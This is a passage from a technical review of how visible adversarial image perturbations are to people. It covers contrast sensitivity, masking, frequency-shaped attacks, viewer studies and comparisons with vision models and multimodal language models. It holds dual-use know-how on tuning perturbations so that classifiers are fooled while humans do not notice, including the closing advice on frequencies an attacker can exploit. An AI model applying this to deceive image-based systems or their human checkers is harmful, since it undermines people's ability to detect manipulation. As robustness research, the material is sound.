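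An ℓ2 limit also lets the attacker concentrate the change in one place. In a 224-pixel color image, a perturbation of ℓ2 size 3 changes each value by about 2 gray levels if it is spread evenly over the whole image. If it is confined to a patch of 32 × 32 pixels, it changes each value in the patch by about 14 levels.

The table probably overstates how hard a 14-cycle wave is to see. The threshold at 2.1 cycles per degree is three times the table's lowest, but the 15 people in the earlier measurement were most sensitive near that frequency. Pattern size may explain the difference, since a block spans a quarter of a degree and contains half a cycle of this wave. A perturbation that repeats across the whole picture is easier to detect.

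Thresholds are also poor predictors of how strong a clearly visible pattern looks. Cai and colleagues describe contrast constancy, in which waves of equal contrast look about equally strong at different frequencies when their contrast is well above the threshold. The contrast sensitivity function is therefore a better guide to faint perturbations than to large ones.

### Masking by the picture

The content of a photograph can hide a perturbation, because a pattern is harder to detect on top of another pattern of similar frequency and orientation. This effect is called masking. Grass or gravel contains fine detail that hides fine noise. A clear sky contains almost none, so both fine noise and smooth blotches stand out against it.

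Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Perception Improvement for Free*, turn this into a limit for each pixel:

tolerance = T + B − 0.3 · min(T, B).

T measures masking by nearby texture and edges, and B depends on the local brightness. B is 17 gray levels for black, about 3 just above mid-gray, and 6 for white. In a smooth mid-gray area, T is zero, so the tolerance is about 3 gray levels. If nearby texture raises T to 10, the tolerance becomes 10 + 3 − 0.9 = 12.1. A uniform ℓ∞ limit of 8 gray levels would be too loose for the smooth area and stricter than necessary for the textured one.

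Researchers disagree about which frequencies make perturbations harder to see. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes low- and mid-frequency patterns as the main approach to making perturbations less visible. *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (2022) treats low-frequency perturbations as more visible. Both can be right, depending on the picture and on where the frequencies fall relative to the peak of human sensitivity. The 2019 method's perturbation isn't limited to one band, since it is smooth where the picture is smooth but may change sharply at edges.

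### What viewers noticed

In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma and colleagues called low-frequency perturbations "indeed perceptible" at the competition's ℓ∞ limit of 16/255, although people could still recognize the pictures. They described perturbations with no frequency restriction as imperceptible even at 32/255. Both were their own judgments of example images, not results from a study of viewers. The perturbations they called perceptible included waves of up to about 64 cycles per image. If the picture spans 10 degrees, that range includes all the frequencies people see best.

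A small viewer study casts doubt on the claim that unrestricted perturbations are invisible at such sizes. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, attack images through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Their method changes the compressed code of a picture and decodes the result, which gives mostly smooth perturbations. They showed eight people single images in random order and asked whether each was original or modified. The study used 50 unaltered images and 50 from each of four attacks:

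| Images | Judged original | Typical change (gray levels) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.5% | – | – | – |
| P2FA | 11.5% | 11.5 | 0.765 | 0.232 |
| GI-FGSM | 19.2% | 13.0 | 0.718 | 0.323 |
| DiffAttack | 57.0% | 17.4 | 0.757 | 0.124 |
| Latent Transfer Attack | 19.0% | 19.7 | 0.742 | 0.235 |

The last three columns show attacks computed on a ResNet-50. Their typical change was calculated from the published signal-to-noise ratios. P2FA and GI-FGSM change pixels directly and leave fine, texture-like noise. DiffAttack uses a diffusion model to make its changes look natural.

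Viewers noticed the smooth perturbations about as often as GI-FGSM's fine noise, even though the smooth ones were about 1.5 times as large. DiffAttack's changes were the hardest to notice, although they were larger than P2FA's, so ℓ2 size didn't reliably predict visibility. The study doesn't isolate the effect of smoothness, because the attacks differ in size and the autoencoder alters fine detail even without an attack. The Latent Transfer Attack also exceeds its limit of 16/255, which it enforces only through a penalty.

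Neither SSIM nor LPIPS, two computed measures of image similarity, ranks the attacks in the same order as the viewers did. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure between two pictures, and a higher score means they are more alike. LPIPS compares the features that a neural network extracts from them, and a lower score means they are more alike. SSIM ranks P2FA as the closest to the originals, but viewers spotted it most often. LPIPS agrees with the viewers that DiffAttack is the least visible, but ranks P2FA ahead of GI-FGSM, while the viewers' results put them in the opposite order. Part of the mismatch may arise because both scores compare each picture with its original, which the viewers did not have.

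People can miss much smaller perturbations even when the original image is beside the altered one. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022), 50 online participants judged whether pairs of images were identical. They detected the smallest perturbations, of size ε = 1, with 51% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers designed these perturbations to disturb neurons in the visual system, not to fool a classifier.

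A direct test would vary the perturbation's frequency band and size separately. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) has a suitable design for testing size, in which 330 participants each judged ten pictures in five versions, one unaltered and four with ℓ∞ limits from 1/255 to 8/255. Repeating it with smooth and fine perturbations would show at which sizes their visibility differs. Such a study should report how often participants call unaltered images perturbed, because a participant who called every image perturbed would be right 80% of the time.

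### Attacks shaped by human vision

Deng and Karam replace the ℓ∞ limit on universal perturbations with a separate limit for each DCT wave, set at twice the estimated just-noticeable difference. On a ResNet-50, an ordinary universal perturbation with an ℓ∞ limit of 10/255 had a fool ratio of 84.2%. Their version reached 84.9% with middle frequencies alone, 91.7% with middle and high frequencies, and 93.6% with all frequencies. Based on example images, they call the middle- and high-frequency version nearly imperceptible.

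Their "middle" band starts at 56 cycles per image for horizontal and vertical waves, which is four times the 14-cycle cutoffs that query attacks use, so the name is misleading in that comparison. The limits apply to each wave separately, and many waves just below their limits can add up to a visible pattern.

Wang, Feng and colleagues tested their tolerances with ten volunteers. Each volunteer saw an attacked image beside the original for two seconds and rated it from 1 (very disturbing) to 5 (almost imperceptible distortion). The researchers applied the tolerances either to pixels or to DCT waves, and adjusted the attacks so that average success rates within each row differed by at most 2 percentage points:

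| Base attack | Uniform limit of 14/255 | Tolerance per pixel | Tolerance per DCT wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.79 | 2.88 | 3.79 |
| Momentum Iterative Method | 2.12 | 3.17 | 3.80 |
| Diverse Inputs Method | 2.15 | 3.15 | 3.58 |

Moving the perturbation to less visible places and frequencies clearly improved the ratings without lowering average success. Human frequency sensitivity may not explain all of the gain in the last column, because the DCT version also uses the full gradient, while the other two use only its signs. The DCT version was also weaker against standard models and stronger against adversarially trained ones, a difference the averages don't show.

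Other attacks push their changes toward fine detail. The 2022 attack on semantic similarity penalizes changes to a picture's low-frequency part. *DASH* (2025) describes AdvDrop as removing high-frequency content that people can't see instead of adding a pattern.

When a perturbation shifts toward high frequencies and also gets smaller, the shift can be credited with an improvement in appearance that came from the smaller size. *Visual-Friendly Concept Protection via Selective Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) adds perturbations to photographs to stop image generators from imitating the people in them. Its frequency constraint lowered the low-frequency share of the perturbation from 60.3% to 49.4%, and the paper attributes the better appearance to both this shift and the smaller changes. But the low-frequency part fell from 17.39 to 6.80 and the high-frequency part from 11.47 to 6.98, so the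 total more than halved. The smaller size alone could explain much of the improvement.

### Human and model sensitivity curves

Cai and colleagues tested 45 vision models on the kinds of patterns that psychologists show to people. They took the angle between a model's feature vectors for a pattern and for a plain gray field as the perceived difference. None of the models matched the human threshold curve, though DINOv2, which learns from unlabeled images, had a similar band-pass shape. The open version of CLIP responded irregularly across frequencies. Both models matched people much better on masking, where one pattern makes another harder to see. The researchers suggest this is because photographs contain many overlapping patterns but few faint waves on plain backgrounds.

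Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested eight models that accept pictures and answer in words. They showed each one noise from a narrow frequency band at 160 contrast levels and asked whether the image contained a pattern, in 25 different wordings. For each frequency, they fitted

P(yes) = 1 − e^(−(c/α)^β),

where c is the contrast and α and β set the curve's position and steepness. The threshold is the contrast at which the model answers "yes" half the time.

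The correlation between the models' curves and the human curve ranged from 0.31 to 0.86, but a model could match the shape of the human curve and still differ from people in sensitivity. Qwen2.5VL-3B had the highest correlation but tied for the largest error, 131.6 on the sensitivity scale. LLaVA-1.5-7B had the smallest error, 109.8, with a correlation of 0.54. Most models were less sensitive than people at low frequencies, and some were more sensitive at high ones.

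The wording of the question changed some models' answers considerably, so the curves partly reflect how the models respond to wording. The fitted formula also assumes that a model never reports a pattern at zero contrast, so a model that tends to answer "yes" would seem more sensitive than it is. Experiments on people often avoid this problem by asking which of two images contains the pattern.

For two of the models, the researchers compared the contrast sensitivity curves with accuracy on a ten-class set of photographs. They added noise from one frequency band at a time, with the same mean squared error in every band. Each model's accuracy fell most when the noise was at the frequencies where its contrast sensitivity peaked. The noise was random, although the researchers call it adversarial, so the result shows average sensitivity rather than the effect of a perturbation chosen to fool the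 model.

An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed needs frequencies at which the model is sensitive and people are not. If the model is more sensitive than people at high frequencies, the attacker would naturally start with fine detail. Perturbations are harder to conceal when the model responds mainly to smooth changes, unless those changes are well below the frequency at which human sensitivity peaks.
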